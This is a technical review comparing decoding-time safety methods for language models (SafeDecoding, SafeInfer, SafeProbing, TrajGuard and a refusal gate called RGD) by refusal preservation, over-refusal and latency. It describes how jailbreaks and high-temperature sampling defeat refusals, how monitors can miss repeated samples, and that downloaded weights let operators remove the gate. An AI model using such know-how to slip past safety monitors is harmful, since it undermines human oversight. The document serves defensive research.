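Changing the token probabilities can preserve about as many refusals as RGD, but it can also make a model refuse many more harmless requests. With SafeDecoding, one such method, Llama-3.1-8B at T=2.0 refused far more harmful prompts than with RGD, but it answered only about a third of the harmless ones in JailbreakBench. Methods that monitor the text as the model writes it can catch harmful responses that a check of the opening misses, but their developers have published little evidence about high temperatures.

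### Steering the first two tokens

Jailbreak prompts disguise a harmful request to get around safety training. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) observed in *SafeDecoding* that even when the most probable first token is "Sure", tokens that could begin a refusal, such as "Sorry", are usually still near the top of the list. Their method raises the probability of these tokens using an "expert", a copy of the model with extra safety training.

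To make the expert, they had the model respond to 36 harmful requests, used GPT-4 to pick out the refusals and fine-tuned the model on those. At each steered position, both models process the text so far. The software finds the smallest k for which the two models' k most probable tokens have at least five in common, and discards everything else. Each remaining token $x$ then gets the probability

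$$P(x) = p(x) + \alpha\,\big(p'(x) - p(x)\big)$$

where $p$ comes from the original model and $p'$ from the expert, and the software rescales the results so that they sum to one. With $\alpha = 0$ this is the original model, and with $\alpha = 1$ it is the expert. Xu and colleagues use $\alpha = 3$, which goes three times as far as the expert does. (Some results are then negative, and the software has to treat those as zero or close to it.)

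They steer only the first two tokens, because steering every token would be slower and would make the responses too cautious. Even so, the formula can turn an answer into a refusal when both models favour the answer. Suppose a harmless prompt has five candidate first tokens, and "I" would begin a refusal:

| First token | Original model | Expert | SafeDecoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Here | 70% | 55% | 25% |
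| I | 10% | 30% | 70% |
| Three others | 20% | 15% | 5% |

The expert is only a little more cautious than the original, but SafeDecoding makes the refusal the most probable outcome.

In the original tests, SafeDecoding cut the success rate of six kinds of jailbreak prompt on Vicuna-7B, an older model with weak safety training, from 40–100%, depending on the kind, to 0–9%. Generation took 7% longer, and the score on MT-Bench, a test of instruction-following, fell only from 6.70 to 6.63 out of 10. The model used greedy decoding after the two steered tokens. In a separate test with top-p sampling, more of the jailbreak prompts succeeded as p increased, because sampling could still pick harmful tokens that the formula had made less probable.

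### SafeDecoding and RGD at T=2.0

Howard and colleagues ran SafeDecoding on Llama-3.1-8B with the same settings. Their software always took the most probable token at the two steered positions, and the model then sampled the rest with p-less truncation. At T=2.0 the results were:

| Measure | Benchmark | Direct sampling | SafeDecoding | RGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy refusals preserved | JailbreakBench | 92.04% | 99.71% | 100.00% |
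| | XSTest | 92.36% | 98.02% | 99.81% |
| | WildJailbreak | 92.11% | 98.59% | 98.54% |
| Harmful prompts refused | JailbreakBench | 86.30% | 99.70% | 92.30% |
| | XSTest | 91.25% | 98.05% | 96.30% |
| | WildJailbreak | 71.92% | 93.39% | 75.65% |
| Harmless prompts answered | JailbreakBench | 88.10% | 33.90% | 86.40% |
| | XSTest | 88.52% | 56.24% | 86.52% |
| | WildJailbreak | 92.96% | 70.86% | 91.94% |

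The two methods preserve similar shares of Llama's greedy refusals, although SafeDecoding controls only two tokens of each response. On WildJailbreak, SafeDecoding preserved 99.37% of these refusals at T=1.0 and 98.59% at T=2.0, while direct sampling preserved 98.50% and 92.11%. So most of the refusals that direct sampling loses are probably lost within the first two tokens. With a looser truncation rule than p-less, more refusals might turn into answers later in the response.

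The methods differ much more on prompts that Llama answers by default. SafeDecoding blocks many harmful requests that Llama would answer even under greedy decoding, which RGD isn't designed to do. Across all three benchmarks, SafeDecoding refuses about 188 more of the 1,300 harmful prompts than RGD, but it also answers about 339 fewer of the 1,350 harmless ones. If the two kinds of error were equally bad, SafeDecoding would be better only if more than about 63% of prompts were harmful, a far larger share than in most real services.

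On prompts that Llama answers under greedy decoding, SafeDecoding's median latency was 4.0% higher than that of direct sampling, compared with 2.3% for RGD. On JailbreakBench, SafeDecoding took only about a third as long as direct sampling, but this figure is misleading on its own because SafeDecoding refused about 63% of the prompts that Llama normally answers, and refusals are short.

SafeDecoding also changes the output distribution for every prompt. In Howard and colleagues' setup, ten stories from one prompt would all start with the same two tokens, but they could diverge after that, so the loss of variety may be small for long texts.

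### Would a better expert help?

Howard and colleagues paired Llama-3.1-8B with the official expert for an earlier version, Llama-3-8B. The formula triples every difference between the two models, including those unrelated to safety training. In a pilot, the two models' top 20 tokens had too few in common at 21.0% of the steered steps. The mismatch also meant running a full second model on its own GPU. A matching expert could share most of the original model's weights, because Xu and colleagues train only a small set of added weights (a LoRA adapter).

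A matching expert might therefore refuse fewer harmless prompts, but probably wouldn't solve the problem. In *SafeInfer*, Banerjee, Layek and colleagues tested SafeDecoding on Llama-2-7B, a model for which Xu and colleagues had built an expert. Refusals of harmless XSTest prompts rose from 17.83% to 80.30%. The good MT-Bench scores are compatible with this because the benchmark's questions about writing, mathematics and coding rarely resemble harmful requests.

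Training a new expert may not work either. In *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the official scripts to train experts for Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. Averaged over seven kinds of jailbreak prompt, SafeDecoding raised the share of safe responses only from 31.0% to 32.7% on Qwen and from 12.3% to 19.3% on Mistral. Some of these prompts are newer than those in the original tests, but SafeDecoding also did much worse on the two kinds that both studies used. Howard and colleagues didn't test SafeDecoding on their other models because no official experts existed for them, so its performance on those models at high temperature is unknown.

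### Steering every token

SafeInfer combines two interventions. The first adds a vector $v$ to the model's internal state at one layer:

$$h' = h + \gamma v$$

To compute $v$, Banerjee and colleagues built about 100 prompts, each containing ten harmful questions with safe answers. They recorded the outputs of the attention heads that matter most when a model learns from examples in its prompt, averaged each head's output over the prompts, and summed the averages. They set $\gamma$ to 0.5.

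The second intervention uses an unsafe model, which they made by fine-tuning on about 100 harmful questions with harmful answers. If $M$ is the steered model's next-token distribution and $U$ the unsafe model's, each token gets the score

$$M(x) - \lambda\,\frac{\max(M(x),\,U(x))}{\sum_y \max(M(y),\,U(y))}$$

with $\lambda = 0.99$. Tokens that the unsafe model strongly prefers lose the most. When the two models agree exactly, the subtraction removes 99% of every token's probability, and rescaling restores the original distribution.

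Small disagreements have large effects, however. Suppose $M$ gives two tokens 50% each, and $U$ gives them 52% and 48%. The first token's score is about 0.500 − 0.505, which is negative, so the second token gets all the probability. If this happens often in ordinary text, SafeInfer would remove much of the variety that a high temperature is meant to add. The paper's benchmarks test whether answers are correct but don't measure how much they vary.

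On six sets of harmful questions, SafeInfer reduced Llama-2's rates of harmful responses from 12.5–49.1% to 1.1–6.1%. Mistral's rates fell from 35.1–72.4% to 21.5–48.3%, which is still high. Refusals of harmless XSTest prompts rose only from 17.83% to 20.09% for Llama-2 and stayed at 5.22% for Mistral. The lowest rate of harmful responses, 1.1%, was on HarmEval, which also supplied the examples for both interventions, so some test questions had probably appeared in training. Banerjee and colleagues report no sampling temperature.

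Adversarial contrastive decoding gets its contrast from prompts instead of a second model. According to Howard and colleagues, it learns two opposing "soft prompts", which are sequences of vectors used in place of words. One pushes the model towards safe responses and the other towards harmful ones, and the difference between the resulting probability distributions steers the output. Howard and colleagues discuss the method only as related work and did not test it at high temperature.

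Self-CD, a simpler form of contrastive decoding, compares the model's next-token probabilities with and without a written safety instruction. In tests by Banerjee and colleagues, it reduced Llama-2's rate of harmful responses to between 3.3% and 20.0%, depending on the dataset, but Mistral's rate was still 31.8–63.6%. Such a method can only amplify a difference that the instruction makes, so it presumably helps less with a model that tends to ignore safety instructions.

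### SafeProbing: would a disclaimer fit here?

A monitor checks the response as the model writes it, without changing the probabilities. SafeProbing, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in January 2026, is based on the observation that models sometimes add a disclaimer after writing something harmful. This suggests that the model has information about the harm even while it complies.

At a random 20% of positions, the software appends the words "Note that this is" to the partial response and measures how strongly the model expects "illegal and unethical" to follow. If that phrase consists of the tokens $d_1, \dots, d_n$, and $s$ is the appended text, the loss is

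$$L_t = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(d_i \mid x,\, y_{\le t},\, s,\, d_{<i})$$

A low loss means the disclaimer is a likely continuation of the text. If the loss is below 2.0 (an average probability of about 13.5% per token), the system stops and returns a fixed refusal. Otherwise it discards the disclaimer and continues the response. A lightly fine-tuned copy of the model computes the loss, while the original model writes the response.

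The timing of the check matters a lot. In one example, a model wrote a guide to identity theft. The loss was 4.37 after the introduction, 0.16 after the first specific instructions, and 5.29 after a closing paragraph about prevention. A single check of the finished text would have passed the guide. For one kind of jailbreak prompt, checking only at the end raised Qwen2.5's share of safe responses from 26.7% to 28.8%, while checking 5% of positions raised it to 93.1%.

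SafeProbing raised the average share of safe responses across the seven kinds of jailbreak prompt from 31.0% to 95.1% on Qwen2.5 and from 12.3% to 98.2% on Mistral. The results on AdvBench, which uses plain harmful requests, are more relevant to refusals lost at high temperature. Mistral's share of safe responses there rose from 44.4% to 97.3%, while Qwen2.5's responses were already almost all safe. With SafeProbing, Qwen2.5 refused 18 of 250 harmless XSTest prompts and Mistral refused 11.

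The default setting makes generation 48% slower. Checking 5% of positions slows it by only 12% and is nearly as effective, so it looks like the better choice. Zhao and colleagues don't report results at different temperatures.

### TrajGuard: where is the internal state heading?

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TrajGuard*, published in April, monitor the model's internal state instead of asking about a disclaimer. They collected internal states for 8,000 harmless and 10,000 harmful instructions and modelled each group as a cloud with a centre and a spread. For each new token, the software computes

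$$r_t = d_{\text{harmless}}(h_t) - d_{\text{harmful}}(h_t)$$

where each $d$ is the distance from the internal state to the centre of a cloud, adjusted for the cloud's spread in each direction. A rising $r_t$ means that the response is moving away from the harmless cloud and towards the harmful one.

Individual values are noisy, so the software averages them over eight tokens and eight layers to get $\bar r_t$, and then smooths the result:

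$$p_t = 0.2\,\bar r_t + 0.8\,p_{t-1}$$

If $p_t$ stays above a threshold for three tokens in a row, the system pauses generation and uses the same model, with separate instructions, to classify the partial response as safe or unsafe. The system stops the response if it is classified as unsafe; otherwise, it resets the score to zero and continues generating.

The average success rate across 12 kinds of jailbreak prompt fell from 57% to 4% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 75% to 10% on Mistral-7B. False alarms on XSTest rose by only 1.5 percentage points on Vicuna. The second step is largely responsible for this small increase, because without it the false-alarm rate on harmless prompts rose by 18.4 points.

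The reported delay is 5.2 milliseconds per token. A separate measurement of 190 milliseconds per response is consistent with this only if the responses averaged fewer than 40 tokens. At 5.2 milliseconds per token, a 1,000-token story would take about five seconds longer, whereas RGD's delay doesn't grow with the length of the response.

All the TrajGuard tests used greedy decoding. Liu and colleagues set the threshold so that 99.5% of the scores on harmless text fall below it. At T=2.0, harmless text contains more unlikely words, so its scores may vary more. A developer would at least need to reset the threshold on text sampled at the temperature they plan to use.

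### What monitoring catches

RGD usually abandons an ordinary answer after one to three tokens, whereas TrajGuard typically stopped harmful responses after 18 to 33. TrajGuard took about 86 tokens for one kind of jailbreak prompt, which wraps the request in layers of fiction. Checking only the opening could not have caught these cases if the opening looked like an ordinary answer.

Monitors can also catch a response that begins as a refusal and then complies. Xu and colleagues found this in 31 of 250 responses with SafeDecoding. RGD would return such a response if greedy decoding produced it. A monitor also checks the sampled text, whereas RGD checks nothing after it releases a prompt.

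However, if the service displays each word as the model produces it, the user may already have read part of a harmful response before the monitor stops it. Holding back the most recent 30 or so tokens would reduce this risk but delay the first words. RGD makes its decision before the user sees anything.

Repeated sampling is also harder on a monitor. Suppose it catches 95% of harmful responses, independently each time. If all ten samples for a prompt are harmful, the chance that at least one gets through is

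$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 40\%$$

In practice, the chance would probably be lower, because similar responses would fool the monitor in similar ways, making its errors correlated. RGD avoids this problem for the refusals it recognises, because it normally returns the same text every time.

Monitors also have a different aim from RGD. If sampling turns a mistaken refusal into a harmless answer, a monitor lets the answer through, so it would score badly on greedy-refusal preservation even if it stopped every harmful response. Letting such answers through would be an advantage over RGD for a developer who cares more about harm than about consistent refusals.

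### Could selective sampling protect refusals?

Selective sampling, which Troshin and colleagues introduced in October 2025, decodes greedily only where a small classifier predicts that a random draw is risky. They built it for mathematics, where software can check whether the final answer is right.

To adapt it to refusals, a developer would first need new training labels. One way to get them is to take a greedy refusal up to position $t$, draw the next token at high temperature, let the model finish the response and have a judge label it. With $g$ as the greedy refusal, the risk at position $t$ is

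$$\text{risk}_t = P(\text{final response is not a refusal} \mid x,\, g_{<t},\, \text{random draw at } t)$$

With ten draws at each position of a 30-token refusal, this would take 300,000 continuations for 1,000 prompts. The developer could probably avoid most of these by sampling only at the first few positions, where most refusals seem to be decided. The labels would also be less reliable than in mathematics, because judges sometimes misclassify indirectly worded refusals.

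The training set would also need harmless prompts, including some with alarming words. Otherwise, the classifier might treat the start of every response as risky, and all the stories from one prompt would open the same way. Wrongly flagging a position in an ordinary answer changes the output distribution, so selective sampling can't provide RGD's guarantee for released prompts. The risk also depends on the temperature and truncation rule, so labels collected at T=1.0 would understate the risk at T=2.0.

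Gating could have trouble recovering when the classifier misses a risky position. If the classifier fails to flag the first token and the model samples "Sure", greedy decoding at the second token will probably continue the answer. A developer could reduce this risk by setting a lower threshold for flagging the first few tokens, but the openings would then be more uniform.

The possible benefit is that refusals could vary, unlike with RGD. "I'm sorry" and "I can't help" both usually lead to a refusal, so a well-trained classifier would allow either.

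### The methods side by side

The table also includes prompt classifiers and deeper safety training. "Variety" means how much the responses to one prompt can differ.

| Method | What it changes | Prompts affected | Extra models | Effect on variety | High-temperature tests of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RGD | Returns the greedy response instead of a sample | Those whose greedy response opens as a known refusal | None | None for at least 98.1% of prompts the model answers; refusals are fixed | Seven models, up to T=2.0 |
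| Prompt classifiers | Use greedy decoding, a fixed refusal or an inserted opening | Flagged prompts | A classifier, or a readout on the model itself | Lost or reduced on flagged prompts | Seven models, up to T=2.0, with greedy decoding only |
| SafeDecoding | Probabilities of the first two tokens | All | A safety-tuned expert | Same first two tokens each time, as tested | One model, up to T=2.0, with a mismatched expert |
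| SafeInfer | Internal state and token probabilities | All | An unsafe model | Probably reduced | No temperature reported |
| Adversarial contrastive decoding | Token probabilities | All | None, but two learned soft prompts | Probably reduced | Not in the RGD comparison |
| SafeProbing | Stops the response | Those whose response triggers the check | A fine-tuned copy | None unless triggered | No temperature reported |
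| TrajGuard | Stops the response | Those whose response triggers the check | None | None unless triggered | Greedy decoding only |
| Selective sampling | Uses greedy decoding at risky tokens | All | A small classifier | Reduced at risky tokens | Tested on mathematics, not refusals |
| Deeper safety training | The model's weights | All | None after training | Not measured | One older model, with several settings varied at once |

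## Where does a refusal gate offer no protection?

RGD does nothing about harmful requests that a model answers under greedy decoding. On average, the seven models tested answered about one in six of the harmful benchmark prompts under greedy decoding. Whoever runs the model can also switch the gate off, which matters for models that anyone can download. The gate's value for reasoning models, long conversations and agents is unknown, because the tests used single prompts and models that weren't reasoning.

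### Harmful prompts the model answers anyway

The rates that Howard and colleagues report make it possible to count how many of the 1,300 harmful prompts did not get a refusal:

| Model | Greedy decoding | Direct sampling, T=2.0 | RGD, T=2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 281 | 316 | 281 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 165 | 196 | 161 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 148 | 261 | 134 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 215 | 230 | 199 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 173 | 249 | 159 |
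| Gemma-4-12B | 270 | 282 | 255 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 279 | 312 | 259 |
| Average | 219 | 264 | 207 |

RGD removes only about a fifth of the non-refusals that direct sampling produces. Most of the rest are on prompts that the model also answers under greedy decoding. These models therefore answer far more harmful prompts because of gaps in their default refusal policy than because of temperature.

Some of these responses are harmless, since a model can answer a harmful question with general information. It is unclear how many are harmful. The judges found low rates of harmful text at T=2.0, but those rates don't cover prompts whose greedy answer was already harmful.

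The share of prompts that models answer under greedy decoding also depends on the dataset, averaging 5% on JailbreakBench, 13% on XSTest and 19% on WildJailbreak, where all the prompts were plain requests. People write disguised requests to make a model comply, so models would presumably answer more of those, and RGD would release them to sampling.

### Is greedy decoding the right policy to protect?

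Howard and colleagues accept this limit because they think training or a separate moderation layer should handle refusal policy. Some commercial services already have such a layer. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, Claude Fable 5.2 runs safety classifiers, and developers can have most declined requests rerun on another model.

The argument works well for harmful prompts, because when RGD releases one, the result is no worse than with direct sampling. It is less convincing for mistaken refusals, which RGD makes permanent. Howard and colleagues point out that training a model to refuse fewer harmless prompts also reduces mistaken refusals under RGD. Until then, a user who gets a mistaken refusal has to reword the request.

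Greedy decoding also may not represent the developer's policy. Training shapes the whole distribution of responses, and the models already lost about 3% of their greedy refusals at T=1.0, which leaves the learned probabilities unchanged. If a developer tested and approved a model at T=1.0, adding the gate would make it somewhat stricter than the approved version.

### Who controls the decoding settings?

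RGD is part of the serving software and leaves the model's weights unchanged. On a hosted service, a customer may be able to raise the temperature but can't remove the gate. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without it, and all seven models in the tests are publicly available. RGD therefore protects against losing refusals by accident, but not against an operator who wants to remove them. Deeper safety training is part of the weights, so it stays in place under any decoding settings, although further fine-tuning can weaken it.

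Hosted services increasingly don't let customers choose a temperature. The main rules are in OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, the Anthropic migration guide and Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide*. For earlier Claude models, the rules are in the *Claude Fable 5* page on AWS, Amazon's cloud platform, and in the documentation of OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many companies' models.

| Model | Can the customer set the temperature? |
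|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning effort set to "none" |
| Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Mythos 5.2 | No, developers should omit it |
| Claude Fable 5 on AWS | Only to 1.0, the same as leaving it unset |
| Claude Opus 4.7 through OpenRouter | No, the setting has no effect |
| Gemini 3 | Yes, but Google strongly recommends 1.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | No, the setting has no effect |

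For the three OpenAI models in the second row, this is an inference from OpenAI's instruction to developers to remove the setting unless reasoning effort is "none". Google has also said that later generations of Gemini will reject requests that include a temperature.

High-temperature sampling is mainly possible on downloadable models, where the gate is optional, and on a few commercial models with reasoning switched off. The most likely user of RGD is an organisation that hosts an open model, wants varied text and has its own reasons to keep the refusals.

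A company that fixes the temperature at 1.0 could still run the gate on its own servers, but it would gain less, because sampling at 1.0 loses fewer refusals than sampling at higher temperatures.

An outside developer could imitate RGD with two requests on a model that accepts a temperature setting. The developer would first request a few tokens at T=0, then request a sampled response if those tokens didn't match a refusal opening. The second request would add delay. This method can't work where the temperature is fixed, because the developer can't get a greedy response.

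Some alternatives are also unavailable on some models. The GPT-6 models don't return token probabilities when reasoning is on, so an outside developer can't use a first-token classifier. Claude Fable 5.2 rejects requests that include the start of the response, so a developer can't insert a refusal opening.

### Short responses to single prompts

The largest model tested has 27 billion parameters, and the leading commercial models are probably much larger. Size alone didn't seem to make refusals more stable in these tests, but larger models may word their refusals differently, and RGD depends on that wording.

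Responses were limited to 128 tokens. In 30 of the 31 cases where a model began to comply and then refused, the refusal came within the first 64 tokens, so the limit probably hid few late refusals. The limit matters more for judging the quality of ordinary answers, because high-temperature sampling has many more chances to go wrong in a 1,000-token story. The rates of degenerate text in the main tests may therefore understate the problem for longer writing.

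The evaluation also works only for English, or at least for text in the Latin alphabet. The degeneracy detector flags any response in which more than 10% of the letters fall outside the basic English set, so a good refusal in Russian or Hindi would count as degenerate. The gate would have trouble with such a refusal too, because its openings are English phrases, and an operator would need a new list of openings for each language.

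A system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model, could cause similar problems. If an operator told a shop's assistant to discuss only orders, and it declined other requests with "I can only help with orders", RGD would release those requests unless that phrase was on its list. Howard and colleagues learned each model's openings under the same chat format and settings as in their tests, so an operator who changes the set-up should probably repeat that step.

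RGD preserved more refusals on the other two benchmarks than on WildJailbreak, even though the openings were learned only from WildJailbreak prompts. The learned lists therefore seem to carry over to other plain English prompts.

### Models that reason before they answer

Five of the seven models have a reasoning mode, which Howard and colleagues disabled. With reasoning on, a response starts with a chain of thought. Kainan and Zychlinski note that it often begins with phrases such as "So, the user asked" or "I need to". These openings reveal little about whether the model will refuse, so a gate that checked them would release nearly every prompt.

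One remedy is to let the greedy probe run through the whole chain of thought and then check the opening of the answer. If the chain of thought is $m$ tokens long, the answer $n$ tokens and the part of the answer that the gate checks $k$ tokens, generation takes longer by a factor of about

$$\frac{2m + k + n}{m + n}$$

With 2,000 tokens of thought, a 500-token answer and three tokens to check, the slowdown factor is 1.8, almost as high as for generating a full greedy response first. RGD would therefore lose most of its speed advantage. It could save time by keeping the greedy chain of thought and sampling only the answer, but every answer to a given prompt would follow from the same reasoning, so the outputs would no longer have the same distribution as direct sampling.

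Reasoning may also be unreliable under greedy decoding. Google warns that setting Gemini 3's temperature below 1.0 can cause looping or worse performance, particularly in complex mathematics and reasoning. A greedy probe that gets stuck in a loop might reach its length limit before starting an answer.

Even a complete greedy chain of thought is only one of many the model could sample. At T=2.0, 57% of Qwen2.5's samples repeated the first four tokens of a greedy refusal, so the probe resembled what the model would often write, but almost no sample would repeat 2,000 tokens of greedy reasoning. If some chains of thought lead to a refusal and others to an answer, the greedy one may not reliably show what the model usually does.

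A gate could instead insert an empty chain of thought, as Kainan and Zychlinski did. This would take little compute, but the gate would then test how the model responds without thinking. An outside developer couldn't do this with Claude Fable 5.2, because its thinking is always on.

A linear readout at the end of the prompt is another option. It would suit a model trained to decide whether to refuse before it starts reasoning, as in Chen and colleagues' PreSafe method. In other reasoning models, the decision may not exist yet by the end of the prompt.

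### Conversations and agents

In a conversation, the prompt includes everything the user and the model have written so far. RGD could run a new probe at each turn with little extra compute, because the server can reuse the cached history. But if the earlier replies were sampled at high temperature, two users who ask the same questions will have different histories and may get different greedy responses at the third turn. The gate would protect a refusal at that turn, but earlier random draws would already have influenced whether the model refuses.

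A lost refusal could also affect later turns. Once a model has complied with a harmful request, its answer becomes part of the prompt, and its greedy response to the next request may be to comply again. RGD would then let the model sample its response. Conversely, a mistaken refusal early in a conversation could make the model more cautious about harmless questions later.

There is a little evidence that refusal signals persist after earlier messages. Kainan and Zychlinski included chats in which a harmful message followed a harmless exchange, and their first-token classifier still did well overall. But those chats had only two user messages, so the result may not hold for a conversation with fifty.

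An agent is a model that carries out tasks with tools, for example by searching the web, running code or sending email. Its next step is often a tool call, a structured command that looks nothing like a refusal. RGD would therefore sample the call at high temperature from the start, which could also corrupt a file name or address in it.

Agents can be cautious without refusing, for example by asking for clarification, which OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is more likely to do than earlier models. Suppose an agent's greedy response to a vague instruction is "Which of these folders should I delete?" RGD would treat this as an ordinary answer and sample a new response, which might be a command to delete a folder. To prevent this, a gate would also have to recognise requests for confirmation and decisions to stop, which have no standard opening.

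The gate would also have to run before every tool call, because a refusal at step ten doesn't undo an email sent at step nine. The simplest arrangement is probably to decode all tool calls greedily, keep high temperature for text that people will read, and have a separate system check each command before it runs. Asynchronous monitoring, such as OpenAI's monitoring of GPT-6 Astra for misalignment, is less useful here because an alert could arrive after the agent has acted.

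### When the same prompt gets a different decision

Howard and colleagues acknowledge that RGD's protection of refusals is empirical and depends partly on how repeatable the greedy probe is. On a real server, batching and caching can cause small rounding differences that change the probe's result.

Rounding changes the chosen token only when two tokens are nearly tied. Many servers calculate scores in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. If the two leading tokens differ by one such step, the odds between them at T=1 are

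$$e^{0.125} \approx 1.13$$

or about 53% to 47%. A single rounding step could reverse their order. A refusal token with a 99% probability and one rival leads by about 4.6, or 37 steps, so rounding is very unlikely to dislodge it.

Only borderline prompts are at risk. If "I'm" and "The" are almost tied as the first token, and only "I'm" begins a known refusal, a user who sends the same prompt once when the server is quiet and once when it is busy could get a refusal one time and an answer the other.

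The 5–12% flip rates Larsen measured at T=0 overstate the risk to a probe. Some flips were judge noise, and many of the text differences probably arose after the part of the response that RGD would read.

The RGD tests suggest a smaller effect. The random seed shouldn't affect the gate's decisions, so any variation between seeds must come from the greedy probe. The share of ordinary prompts that went to sampling had a standard deviation of at most 0.32 percentage points across the ten seeds. A changed probe explained only about 3% of the refusals that RGD missed.

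In these tests, Howard and colleagues sent requests in batches of 32 and reset the cache between passes, whereas a public server handles varying numbers of requests with whatever is already in its cache. An operator could measure the effect on a live service by sending the same borderline prompts at different times of day. Storing the gate's decision for each prompt would give exact repeats the same decision, but a small change in wording would still trigger a new probe.

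### Code and replication

The test results for RGD come from the team that developed it. Howard and colleagues say they will make their code public. Larsen's results independently support the premise that refusals become less stable as temperature rises, but Larsen didn't test the gate.

An outside team could repeat the main experiment with fairly modest resources, because the models, judges and benchmarks are all public. Five of the seven models ran on a single consumer graphics card with 32 GB of memory. For each model, the team would need 16,500 responses to learn the refusal openings and 79,500 to test one method at all three temperatures. Without the original code, they would also have to rebuild the text matching and the restart from the cache, and small differences in either could change which refusals the gate recognises.

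SafeDecoding did much worse in other teams' tests than in its developers' own, which shows why independent tests matter. RGD changes a model's behaviour less than SafeDecoding does, so a similar gap is less likely. The most informative replication would use new prompts, longer responses and a model whose refusals rarely begin with an apology.
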